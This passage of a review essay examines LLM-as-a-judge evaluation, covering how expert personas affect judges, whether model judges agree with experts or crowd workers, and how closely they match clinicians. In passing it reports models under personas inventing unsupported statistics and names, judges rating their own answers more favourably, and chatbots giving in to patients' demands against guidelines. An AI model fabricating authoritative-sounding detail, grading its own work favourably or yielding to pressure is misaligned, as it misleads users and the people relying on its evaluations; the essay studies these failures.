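Part of the added depth came from longer answers. After Ji and colleagues adjusted for length, the gain for the Qwen models shrank from 0.97 points to 0.36, which is still a real effect. Longer answers also gave the models more room to invent details. Among 321 responses in which the largest Qwen model, under a persona, had stated specifics without support, about a third contained unsupported statistics, and a quarter named people, organizations or similar specifics. The researchers call this "authoritative specificity", and it is close to what we would expect from the argument from imitation. Experts often give precise figures, so a model imitating an expert supplies figures whether or not it has accurate ones.

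### Who scored the gains?

Most of the reported improvements depend on the opinion of another model:

| Effect of the persona | Study | Scored by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower accuracy on MMLU | Hu and colleagues | Answer key |
| Better format and tone | Hu and colleagues | Model judge |
| More refusals of harmful requests | Hu and colleagues | Model judge |
| Little change on most factual and reasoning tasks | Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Answer key |
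| More depth, less clarity | Xiao and colleagues | Model judge |
| More depth | Ji and colleagues | Model judge |
| Less obedience to instructions | Ji and colleagues | Program |

The refusal result is fairly safe because refusals are easy to recognize. The depth result is less certain. If model judges favour professional wording, a persona can earn a higher score by changing the wording alone, and the evidence that personas make models more expert becomes circular. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may have had this preference. Their longer role descriptions were also designed to encourage professional terminology, so some of the gain in depth could reflect the judge's preference for that terminology.

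While building PRISM, Hu and colleagues had Mistral-7B score its own answers. It rated the ones it had written as a mathematician higher in 68 of 100 comparisons, although a stronger outside judge found that the persona had cut its maths score from 9.05 to 6.10 out of ten. For example, without the persona, the model correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but as a mathematician it miscounted the outcomes. The self-judge was apparently rewarding long, step-by-step working. Hu and colleagues then had it compare the two answers side by side, in both orders.

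Other research describes a related weakness called authority bias. *BiasScope* (2026) defines it to include trusting phrases such as "studies show", whether or not the content is sound. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that an answer with invented citations to telecoms standards could outscore a correct answer with no citations. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o favoured answers labelled "Expert" over those labelled as human or machine-written. The judges in that study explained their choices by the clarity or completeness of the text, so a judge's stated reasons may not reveal the bias.

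Ji and colleagues did the most to rule this out. Three people scored 100 pairs of responses without knowing which had used a persona. They agreed with the model judge (a kappa of 0.60 to 0.70) about as much as they agreed with one another (0.62), which shows that the judge applied the checklist much as people would. But a model also wrote the checklist, so the result doesn't show that a cardiologist would consider the cardiology responses deep.

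Four models also scored the same 200 pairs. All four rated the content produced with the persona as deeper, although the gain was only 0.05 points for Claude Opus 4.8, against 0.28 to 0.37 for the others. Correctness scores rose slightly with the persona for the Qwen and Gemini judges and fell slightly for the GPT and Claude judges. The gain in depth therefore probably doesn't just reflect one judge's preferences, but the effect on correctness remains unknown.

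### From answering to judging

A judge mainly outputs a verdict, such as "four out of five", which has no tone or layout, so much of what a persona changes in an answer cannot appear in a judgment. For instance, Xiao and colleagues found that personas make writing less clear, but that is not evidence about whether a judge can recognize clear writing. Szymanski and colleagues saw agreement on clarity fall, but by only three comparisons.

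A persona's effect on strictness is more likely to carry over to judging, since a persona that makes a model refuse more often could also make it fail more answers. In the search experiments by Mohtadi and colleagues, personas mostly changed how strictly the models graded and seldom reversed a judgment. With domain-expert personas, GPT-4o's individual labels agreed less with the human labels, but its ranking of the search engines stayed about as close to the human ranking. The agreement between rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.94 and 0.90 on the two collections without personas, and between 0.90 and 0.93 with them. Like consistent leniency, a shift in strictness matters less for ranking systems than for deciding which answers a patient may see.

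The damage to factual accuracy could carry over to judging too, because choosing between two answers is much like choosing between A and B on a test, particularly if the judge has to respond at once. Letting the judge reason first may not remove the problem, since *SLMJury* found that reasoning made some judges more sensitive to their personas. The paper suggests that every extra step of reasoning gives the persona another chance to influence the result.

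The drop in instruction-following is harder to apply to judges, because Ji and colleagues' instructions governed the text that a model wrote, and a judge writes little. But a rubric is also a list of explicit instructions. A persona might lead a judge to rely on its general idea of a good dietitian's answer and miss a line saying to fail any answer that omits the insulin warning. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

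They also leave open whether a persona changes which answers a judge favors. A model that writes in professional language when told it is a dietitian might also reward such language more when it grades, which would make authority bias worse. A direct test would run the judge, with and without the persona, on pairs of answers in which the wrong one sounds more expert. For the man with diabetes, one answer could be a polished plan for skipping breakfast, full of clinical terms, and the other could be two plain sentences telling him to check with his diabetes team because of the insulin.

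## Do model judges side with experts or with crowd workers?

An expert persona can help most if a judge without one tends to pick the answers that the public would pick. Szymanski and colleagues suspected this, and repeated their study with crowd workers, who are paid raters recruited online without specialist training. Ten crowd workers per field read the same 25 questions as the dietitians or psychologists and picked the better answer overall. Without the persona, GPT-4 agreed with the crowd workers 80% of the time in both fields, compared with 64% for the dietitians and 60% for the psychologists. The expert persona lowered its agreement with the crowd workers to 76% in both fields and raised its agreement with the experts by four points.

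Two years later, Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reported almost the opposite. A model judge scored 1,600 news summaries already rated by three people with a background in summarization research and by five crowd workers. Depending on the quality being rated, the judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers' average.

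### How firm is the result in dietetics and mental health?

Szymanski and colleagues report that GPT-4 agrees with crowd workers significantly more often than with experts (p < 0.0001). By that figure, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one study in 10,000 if GPT-4 agreed equally well with both groups. Such a low p-value is hard to get from 25 questions. In dietetics, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers on 20 questions and with experts on 16, and a chi-squared test on those counts gives a p of about 0.2. The reported figure seems to require treating all 250 verdicts in each group (ten people times 25 questions) as independent.

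They aren't independent, because if GPT-4 makes an odd choice on one question, most of the ten people will disagree with it together. The dietitians' agreement with one another gives an idea of how much this matters. When two dietitians pick the same answer, they either both match GPT-4 or both contradict it, and this happened 75% of the time. If each matched GPT-4 64% of the time at random, it would happen 0.64² + 0.36² = 54% of the time. The correlation between two dietitians' results follows from the same formula as Cohen's kappa:

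ρ = (0.75 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.46

Each question has nine other raters, so the 250 verdicts are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

n = 250 / (1 + 9 × 0.46) = 49

If the crowd workers' verdicts overlapped as much as the dietitians' did, p would be about 0.08 in dietetics and, by the same method, about 0.03 in mental health. The gap is probably real because it is in the same direction in both fields, but it is much less certain than the published figure suggests.

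The persona's effect is weaker still. With the persona, the figures in dietetics are 76% for crowd workers and 68% for experts, a difference that would have a p-value of about 0.05 even with 250 independent verdicts per group. The drop from 80% to 76% is one question in 25. If the persona switched GPT-4's verdict from the crowd workers' choice to the experts' choice on a single question in each field, that would explain both the fall in agreement with crowd workers and the rise in agreement with experts.

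### What the crowd workers saw in the summaries

Narayanan's result is based on far more data. The summaries come from SummEval, a public dataset in which 16 systems each summarized the same 100 news articles. Both panels rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The judges were six Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the table gives the correlations for the largest.

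| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowd worker and the other four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The crowd workers weren't clicking at random, because they agreed with one another (last column). A weak judge probably doesn't explain the low correlation with the crowd either, since three human experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did (second-to-last column). Using a larger judge also didn't help predict the crowd's ratings. From the smallest model to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55 (with a dip along the way), while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

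Narayanan measured how much of the variation in each panel's scores depended on which system had written the summary. The share was 18% to 34% for the experts and about 1% for the crowd workers, which is what chance would produce. The crowd's scores depended more on the article, which accounted for 11% to 16% of their variation, against about 6% expected by chance. The crowd workers seem to have responded partly to something all 16 summaries of a story shared, such as its subject. That doesn't help compare summarization systems, which is the dataset's purpose.

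Some of the difference between the panels may come from the experts' second round of rating rather than from their expertise, so it doesn't prove that crowd workers are poor raters. Narayanan leaves the cause open. Both panels had the same instructions, but the experts rated everything twice and could see one another's earlier scores the second time. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters), rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowd workers rated once, without seeing anyone else's scores, and reached 0.49, higher than the experts' first-round score.

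Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, ran two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, on the same summaries. Both judges agreed more with the experts than with the crowd on coherence, consistency and relevance, by 0.41 to 0.97 in Krippendorff's alpha. Like the experts, they treated the four qualities as separate, whereas the crowd workers tended to give a summary similar marks for all four.

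Fluency was the exception. The experts' median score was a perfect 5 for 86% of the summaries, but Gemma 3 matched the experts' score only 13% of the time and Qwen 3.5 only 25%. As a result, both had a negative alpha with the experts, meaning they agreed less than expected by chance. The rubric penalized formatting problems and the summaries were all in lower case, so the judges may have marked down a fault that the experts chose to ignore. The judges still ranked the summaries somewhat as the experts did, which helps explain why Narayanan found a positive correlation for fluency, since consistent strictness doesn't lower a correlation. Haldar and colleagues used the same human ratings, so their study doesn't independently confirm the pattern, but it does show that the pattern isn't limited to one family of models or one prompt.

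Experts and crowd workers disagreed before there were model judges. Fabbri and colleagues, who built SummEval in 2021, found almost no correlation between the two groups' ratings and relied on the experts. That year, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators regrade machine translations that crowd workers had scored. The translators ranked the systems quite differently, and some automatic metrics matched the translators better than the crowd workers did.

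### Emotional support and political texts

Few datasets allow this comparison. Narayanan checked 13 resources used to validate judges, and only SummEval had two identifiable panels rating the same items in enough detail. Two recent studies collected their own ratings from both groups on emotional support, which is closer to specialist work than news summaries are.

The larger of the two studies, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), had three communication experts, a group of crowd workers and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another responded. They used 21 measures, such as whether the response validated the person's emotions. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) had two clinically trained raters, 94 crowd workers and two model judges rate GPT-5.6's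 replies to people venting or seeking advice on Reddit. They looked for soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsement of the user's own version of events.

| Weighted kappa | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Crowd and experts | Experts with one another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumar and colleagues, median of 21 measures | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
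| Chi and colleagues, soothing | 0.67–0.72 | 0.40–0.42 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Chi and colleagues, reframing | 0.65–0.71 | 0.30–0.39 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Chi and colleagues, endorsing | 0.63–0.65 | 0.34–0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The judge was closer to the experts than to the crowd on 20 of the 21 measures Kumar and colleagues used. The exception was again fluency, by a trivial margin. The crowd workers were more generous than the experts on 18 measures. For example, one supporter had replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but another thought the reply validated the person's emotions.

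The figures from Chi and colleagues need more caution, because both experts rated only 60 replies and the crowd workers were very inconsistent. On endorsement, the reliability of a single crowd worker was just 0.08. Each reply had about three of them, and the reliability of their average is roughly:

3 × 0.08 / (1 + 2 × 0.08) = 0.21

The crowd's average endorsement rating has a reliability of only 0.21, so its correlation with any other measure can't be much above 0.45, the square root of 0.21. The judges' agreement with the crowd on endorsement, 0.34 to 0.40, is not far below that ceiling. The low agreement may therefore mostly reflect inconsistency among the crowd workers, and it isn't good evidence that they shared a standard different from the judges'. For soothing and reframing, the ceiling is about 0.7, so noise explains less of the gap. In SummEval, noise explains almost none of it,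 because the average of the five crowd workers was very reliable.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), who were PhD students in political science, compared their own classifications of texts from 14 published studies with those of 13 models and 165 crowd workers. Every model but the oldest agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with the students much less. The students weren't specialists in all 14 subjects, so the study is only a modest test of expertise.

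In one task, clearer instructions raised agreement among the students from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with them. Nakamura and colleagues found that, once the instructions were clear, giving the model a role added relatively little compared with explicit classification rules, as the Bing team had found for search.

### Did the judges learn lay taste?

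Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 sided with the crowd because it was trained on feedback from similar people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback bases a model's reward on which of its answers people prefer. Most of these people are not dietitians or psychologists, so the model might learn what the public likes in an answer about diabetes rather than what a dietitian would approve.

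The crowd workers' 80% fits this theory, but Szymanski and colleagues didn't vary the training, so their result can't show that training was the cause. The other studies are evidence against the more general claim that training on public preferences gives models the public's taste in everything. Narayanan's judges were all tuned to follow instructions, as chatbots are, yet none had a correlation above 0.08 with the crowd on any quality.

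A narrower version is more plausible. A judge may have learned the public's overall preference between two chatbot answers and may rely on it when nobody specifies what to look for. In preference training, raters typically choose the better of two answers, and Szymanski and colleagues gave their crowd workers and GPT-4 almost the same task. By contrast, the studies in which judges sided with experts asked about one defined quality at a time.

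GPT-4's prompt may be enough to explain even this result, without any effect from training. The prompt described the aim as finding the most "accurate and human-preferred answers" and asked for the best output "from a human perspective". A judge that followed those instructions could reasonably side with the general public. The persona prompt kept them and added "You are also a clinical psychologist", so GPT-4 had instructions to represent both groups at once.

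Chi and colleagues found further evidence that overall preference hides what experts look for. GPT-5.6 wrote some replies as a friend and some as a therapist. The judges found that the friend replies endorsed the user's version of events more often, but the crowd workers rated the two kinds almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4.

The age of the models probably matters less than the task. Stronger judges tend to agree more with experts. In *InsightPro*, a 2026 study in which three experts scored 72 research ideas, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra, while the experts' correlation with one another was 0.57. But Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, around the time of the dietetics study, already agreed more with experts than with crowd workers on news summaries.

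In law, it is harder to say whether models side with experts or with the public. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports that on contract questions, most models came closer to lay people than to legal professionals, at least when given a persona. But that study used role-play to simulate ordinary people, so the result may not reflect the models' default view. In *Judge AI* (2026), GPT-4o decided a case more like law students than like professional judges. It followed precedent, while the judges gave more weight to sympathy for the defendant. GPT-4o was therefore more legalistic than the experts, a preference lay people are unlikely to share.

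Researchers could separate these explanations by having dietitians and crowd workers rate the same answers twice, once by overall preference and once against a rubric. They would then run a model on both tasks before and after its preference training. If the training explanation is right, the trained version's ratings should be closer to the crowd workers' than the untrained version's are. If the wording of the task matters more, both versions' ratings should move closer to the dietitians' when they receive the rubric.

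Experts also may not always be the right group to match. For some of the conversations that Kumar and colleagues studied, the people seeking support had rated how understood or cared for they felt. On six of nine measures, the crowd workers came closer to those ratings than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that both groups may just have been generous with their ratings. But if the ratings are sincere, a judge that matches the experts will be worse at predicting whether a reply comforts the person who receives it than one that matches the crowd workers. Similarly, a patient on insulin can tell better than a dietitian whether an answer about skipping breakfast made sense to him, even though the dietitian should judge whether skipping it is safe.

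## How closely do model judges match clinicians?

In a review of 134 healthcare studies, Li and colleagues found moderate to strong agreement between model judges and clinicians in many settings, but agreement varied widely between tasks, rubrics and models. Judges come close to physicians when the prompt spells out what to look for and tend to fall behind when they have to work that out themselves, which seems to explain much of the variation.

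### Diagnosis and treatment

Buckley and colleagues assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a set of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers written by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They used it to test eight general-purpose models as judges, mainly to provide a baseline for PrecepTron, their fine-tuned judge. Each of these judges received the rubric from the original study. For each task, the table shows the general-purpose judge with the highest agreement rate.

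| Task | Best judge | Judge and physicians | Physicians with one another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency department diagnoses | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% (kappa 0.77) | 88% (kappa 0.66) |
| Consultation notes | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% (0.81) | 77% (0.83) |
| Diagnostic reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Difficult published cases | GPT-5 | 87% (0.65) | 92% (0.68) |
| Patient management | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% (0.88) | 95% (0.90) |

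In these agreement rates, a judge agrees with the physicians if its score differs from theirs by at most one point on a five-point scale, or by at most 10% of the maximum score on the other rubrics. By this measure, the best judge reached the physicians' level on three of the five tasks.

On diagnostic reasoning, the judge and the physicians had almost the same agreement rate, but the judge's kappa was 0.12 lower. On patient management, their agreement rates differed by 11 points, but their kappas were almost the same. One likely reason for the management result is that Buckley and colleagues calculated the agreement rate from the total for each case and kappa from the individual questions. If a judge is slightly too harsh on every question, the small errors barely lower a weighted kappa but add up in the total.

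The table also makes the judges look better than they would in practice, because it shows the best judge for each task, chosen after the results were in. A hospital has to choose its judge beforehand, and no single model matched the physicians on all five tasks. Claude was the best judge on three of them but agreed with physicians on only 28% of the diagnostic reasoning answers. Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller model, tied with GPT-5 on the difficult published cases but agreed with physicians on only 17% of the patient management answers.

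Much of the disagreement comes from differences in strictness. On the diagnostic reasoning answers, Gemini gave an average of 74% of the available points, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. A constant correction for each model wouldn't fix this, because strictness also changed with the task. Claude averaged 17 points below the physicians on the difficult published cases and 4 points above them on emergency diagnoses. Raising all of Claude's scores to correct for the published cases would have made its emergency scores even more generous.

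### Matching the average without matching the verdicts

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five model judges on questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Six Rwandan general practitioners rated about 3,000 answers from one to five on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus and likelihood of harm. The judges received the full rubric, four scored examples and an instruction not to reward length. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the clinicians on four of the 11 criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none.

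Even four matches out of 11 overstates how well Claude agreed with the clinicians. Williams and colleagues counted a match when a judge's expected score on a criterion was within 0.2 points of the clinicians', which compares average scores rather than scores on individual answers. If the clinicians gave two answers a 2 and a 4, and the judge gave them a 4 and a 2, that would count as a match because both averages are 3.

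The comparison of individual ratings is less encouraging. The average weighted kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians, and 0.53 between two judges. The clinicians' figure is low even though they had discussed any ratings more than a point apart. Measured by Krippendorff's alpha, the clinicians were slightly more consistent than the judges (0.55 against 0.50), so it isn't certain that models agree with one another more than clinicians do. But alpha fell to 0.37 when Williams and colleagues pooled the two groups, which again suggests that judges and clinicians were applying different standards. A developer could therefore find good agreement between two model judges and still learn little about what a clinician would think.

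Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. But *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a jury of the same Gemini model, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently stricter than panels of human experts. This is more evidence that a judge's strictness on one task is a poor predictor of its strictness on another.

The instruction about length didn't work for every judge. When an answer was one standard deviation longer, the odds of a higher rating were 3.4 times as great from Gemini, 2.6 times from Claude, and 1.2 times from both GPT-5 and the clinicians. When the judges moved from English to Kinyarwanda, the average distance from the clinicians' ratings grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma and 0.12 for GPT-5, but shrank by 0.13 for GPT-OSS.

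### Checking for something specific

Judges do much better when the question is narrow and the prompt supplies the medical knowledge. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedQADE, a benchmark built from flashcards that German medical students use for revision. Each card has a gap to fill, as in "the hormone that lowers blood sugar is ___". Five models answered 3,800 cards, and ten physicians and nine model judges marked the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained.

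The judges were told to act as a medically knowledgeable person with experience marking exams. Otherwise they had the same instructions as the physicians, along with a reference answer for guidance. The instructions included worked examples. In one, the question asks for the universal donor blood group, and "O Rh-negative" is correct but plain "O" is too vague.

All ten physicians marked the same 200 cards. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with their majority verdict. For a fair comparison, Philipp and colleagues measured each physician against the majority of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.71. The judge was slightly below that, with a margin of error of roughly 0.07 either way. Pairs of physicians had a lower average kappa, 0.61, but this isn't comparable with the judge's score because a majority of ten makes fewer random errors than one physician and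 is easier to agree with. The weakest judge, Gemma 3 4B, had a kappa of 0.33 with the majority.

Agreement was higher still in *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether chatbots give in to pressure. Nineteen models each played an emergency doctor while another model played a patient demanding something the guidelines advise against, such as opioids for ordinary back pain or a CT scan for a migraine. Three judges (GPT-4o mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) read each conversation and decided the result by majority vote. The prompt described each judge as an "expert clinical evaluator" and included the guidelines and a definition of each category.

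The judges' majority verdict on whether the doctor gave in had a kappa of 0.96 with one clinician and 0.94 with another, over 95 conversations. The two clinicians had a kappa of 0.94 with each other. This is excellent agreement, but the decision needs little medical skill because the prompt already includes the fact that the scan is unnecessary. A careful reader only has to see whether the doctor agreed to order it.

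A structured scheme also worked well for real patients' questions about surgery. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge used the same four categories as physicians and agreed with them 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85.

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 synthetic health conversations, uses this approach on a large scale. Clinicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and a model judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite an F1 score of 0.79 against clinicians for GPT-4.1, the best of the judges OpenAI tested. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-4.1 matched the human experts on all 34 criteria in OpenAI's comparison.

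Williams and colleagues point to the rubrics to explain why GPT-4.1 matched experts on all 34 criteria there, while newer models matched clinicians on four or fewer of 11 in Rwanda. A HealthBench criterion for the man who takes insulin might be "warns that skipping breakfast could cause low blood sugar". The judge only has to find the warning, because a clinician has already decided that the answer needs one. Under the Rwandan rubric, the judge has to decide whether an answer "omits important information", so it has to know what is important.

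### Did the expert role help?

Two of the four main comparisons gave the judge an expert role, and these are the two in which the judges came closest to the clinicians:

| Study | Expert role in the prompt | What else the judge received | Kappa, judge and clinicians | Kappa, clinicians with one another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | Yes | Guidelines, category definitions | 0.94–0.96 | 0.94 |
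| Philipp and colleagues | Yes | Rubric, reference answer | 0.69 (best judge) | 0.71 (each against the majority) |
| Buckley and colleagues | None mentioned | Rubric | 0.65–0.88 (judges in the table above) | 0.66–0.92 |
| Williams and colleagues | None mentioned | Rubric, four scored examples | 0.22 (average) | 0.32 |

The two studies that gave the judge an expert role don't show that the role improved agreement with clinicians, because neither ran the same judge without it. They also set the simplest questions and gave the judge the most help. Agreement among clinicians varies almost as much as agreement between judges and clinicians, which suggests that the task matters more than the role.

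MedQADE would be good for testing whether the expert persona affects how closely a model judge matches physicians. Its judge prompt differs from the physicians' instructions only in the role, so removing the few lines that assign the role would produce a matched control. Physicians have already labelled the 19,000 answers.

### Judges grading their own answers

Model judges often grade answers from the same model or a closely related one. On MedQADE, four of the five models that both answered and judged rated their own answers more favorably than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, rated its own answers less favorably than those judges did. Differences of this size could easily change the order of two models with similar scores on a leaderboard.

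In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists compared pairs of answers to questions that clinicians had asked in practice. Frontier models then judged the same pairs without being told which model had written each answer. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which model was best, but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its rankings had an average Kendall's tau of −0.20 with the specialists', a weak negative correlation. The model judges also reported wider margins between the models than the specialists did.

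Buckley and colleagues, however, found no systematic self-preference in three frontier judges. In Rwanda, clinicians favoured answers written by other clinicians more than any model judge favoured answers from its own family. The ratings alone can't show whether this was bias or a sound opinion of the answers.

### Noticing what is missing

Patients have trouble spotting an omission because nothing in the answer looks wrong. DeLucia and colleagues tested whether three model judges (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM, which has extra biomedical training) could spot omissions that matter for safety. The judges used rubrics ranging from a simple three-point scale to a detailed checklist.

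The main measure was the AUC, which is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen incomplete answer a lower score than a randomly chosen complete one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, where clinicians had labelled the omissions themselves, no judge had an AUC above 0.56. On answers from HealthBench, the highest AUC was 0.66, but those labels are less trustworthy because GPT-4.1 produced them by applying the clinicians' criteria.

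Such a judge can't save clinicians much reading. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, they would still have to read at least 90% of all the answers, which is no better than choosing answers at random.

Telling the judge to search for omissions and showing it scored examples made it flag more answers but didn't make it better at choosing which ones to flag. With one rubric on the HealthBench answers, Llama's recall rose from 27% to 68% while its AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.64. The prompt made the judge stricter, much as the strict personas in *SLMJury* did. OpenBioLLM, which had further training on medical text, was no better than the general-purpose Llama. If that training doesn't teach a model what a clinician would add, telling the model that it is a clinician seems unlikely to.

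Judges and clinicians also often gave different reasons for the same verdict. When both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed about what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning to avoid weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge wanted general safety advice and a mention of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. This case would count as a match in an agreement rate, but a chatbot trained on the judge's feedback would not learn to mention the weights.

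*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to patients' questions about their eyes, found a similar weakness. On accuracy, the judge had a kappa of 0.79 with a senior ophthalmologist, higher than the 0.66 between the ophthalmologist and a trainee. On completeness, the judge's kappa fell to 0.44, below the two doctors' 0.57. The judge also gave higher marks for completeness than the ophthalmologist did.

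Williams and colleagues appear to contradict this, but they again compare average scores. Their judges were mostly too lenient about irrelevant content but showed no such pattern on omissions, and they conclude that models are better at noticing missing information than unnecessary information. However, a judge could match the clinicians' average by finding the same number of omissions, even if they were different ones. DeLucia and colleagues compared the omissions themselves and found that this often happens.

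### Harm and bias

Most of the studies that examine harm separately are small. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to grade second opinions on difficult cases. They gave it a definition of each criterion and a description of each score from 0 to 3. After they tuned the prompts on physicians' ratings, the judge's average error was 0.50 points for the management plan, 0.63 for factual accuracy and 1.07 for safety.

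The judge did worst on the quality of the final conclusion, with an average error of 1.67, even though this was the only criterion for which it saw the correct diagnosis. Giving every answer 1.5 points would have been more accurate, since every possible score is within 1.5 points of that. The criterion combines clarity, evidence, the right diagnosis and a suitable degree of confidence into one score, so the judge and the physician may have weighed these parts differently. But the averages for all the criteria are consistent with only six or nine physician ratings per criterion, which is too few to rank the criteria with much confidence.

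*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* tested a judge on ten cases of childhood arthritis. Adding the judge's scores to the rheumatologists' raised the agreement rate on factual consistency, treatment and attention to the patient's views, but lowered it by 8% on safety. Ten cases are too few to prove much on their own, but the result is in line with the safety scores from Bokov and colleagues.

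Clinicians often disagree with each other about harm. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, notes that disputed labels for subtle qualities such as harm and empathy limit how well any judge can do, as does the small number of seriously harmful examples in most datasets. A judge isn't necessarily wrong when its safety score differs from a physician's.

In Rwanda, the judges failed most clearly on demographic bias. Almost every judge gave almost every answer a perfect score for avoiding it, although the local clinicians saw bias in some answers. Most judges also didn't penalize irrelevant content. Both problems were in the text, which suggests that judges can miss problems in what an answer says, as well as in what it leaves out. They may do better when the rubric specifies what to look for. "Did the doctor agree to the scan?" does so, while "is this answer biased?"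 leaves the judge to recognize what a Rwandan clinician would object to.

### Evasion and doubt

Peng and colleagues also included an "avoidance" label for conversations in which the chatbot avoided the patient's request without clearly refusing it. One clinician applied the label to 5 of the 95 conversations and the other to 10. Among the model judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash applied it to 7.4% of conversations, a rate between the two clinicians', but GPT-4o mini and Grok-4 Fast never applied it, so it was never the majority verdict.

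The judges seem to have counted most of these conversations as appropriate refusals. Their majority vote found 53 appropriate refusals, while the clinicians found 47 and 42, and the differences of 6 and 11 are close to the number of conversations each clinician had called evasive. This has little effect on a count of chatbots that gave in, but it matters much more to a patient who leaves the conversation without knowing whether he needs a scan. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) similarly found all four of its judges more permissive than the stricter of two clinicians about whether answers showed appropriate uncertainty.

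Model judges also rarely express doubt about their verdicts. MedQADE instructed physicians and models to abstain if they lacked the expertise to mark an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on no more than about 0.5% of answers overall, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained. The two smallest judges abstained most, on 4% and 6% of answers, but not much more often on hard questions than on easy ones.

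The expert role may have contributed to this. The prompt tells the judge that it is medically knowledgeable, then lets it abstain if it isn't knowledgeable enough, so a judge that accepts the role has little reason to abstain. Philipp and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a persona could leave a judge's agreement with physicians unchanged and still make the judge less useful, because a hospital could no longer rely on abstentions to decide which answers a physician should check.

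### Mental health

The evidence on mental health is more limited. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns chatbot replies to people showing signs of psychosis, cites an earlier study by Park and colleagues in which judges agreed very little with human raters. The 2026 paper suggests that the earlier study's ten-point scale may have lowered agreement, as may its broad criteria, which weren't written for any particular condition.

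Chi and colleagues' results on emotional support fit that explanation. Their judges rated specific behaviours and agreed fairly well with clinically trained raters on soothing and reframing. By contrast, the judges that DeLucia and colleagues tested had to find unspecified omissions in a set of answers that included mental health advice, and did little better than chance.

A reply to someone in distress can be warm and offer a helpful new perspective but never ask whether the person is in danger. A judge that scores only warmth and perspective might agree closely with a psychologist on both and still pass the reply. Someone who knows to ask about danger has to write a separate criterion for it.

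## How closely do model judges match experts in law, business and science?

Two studies in law tested GPT-4o as a judge and reached very different results. Both prompted GPT-4o to act as an examiner and gave it a correct solution for comparison. When grading answers to Swiss law exams, it gave scores about one point out of ten higher than the experts did. When grading judgments written for a Polish legal examination, it gave 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the examining committee gave 8 to 37.

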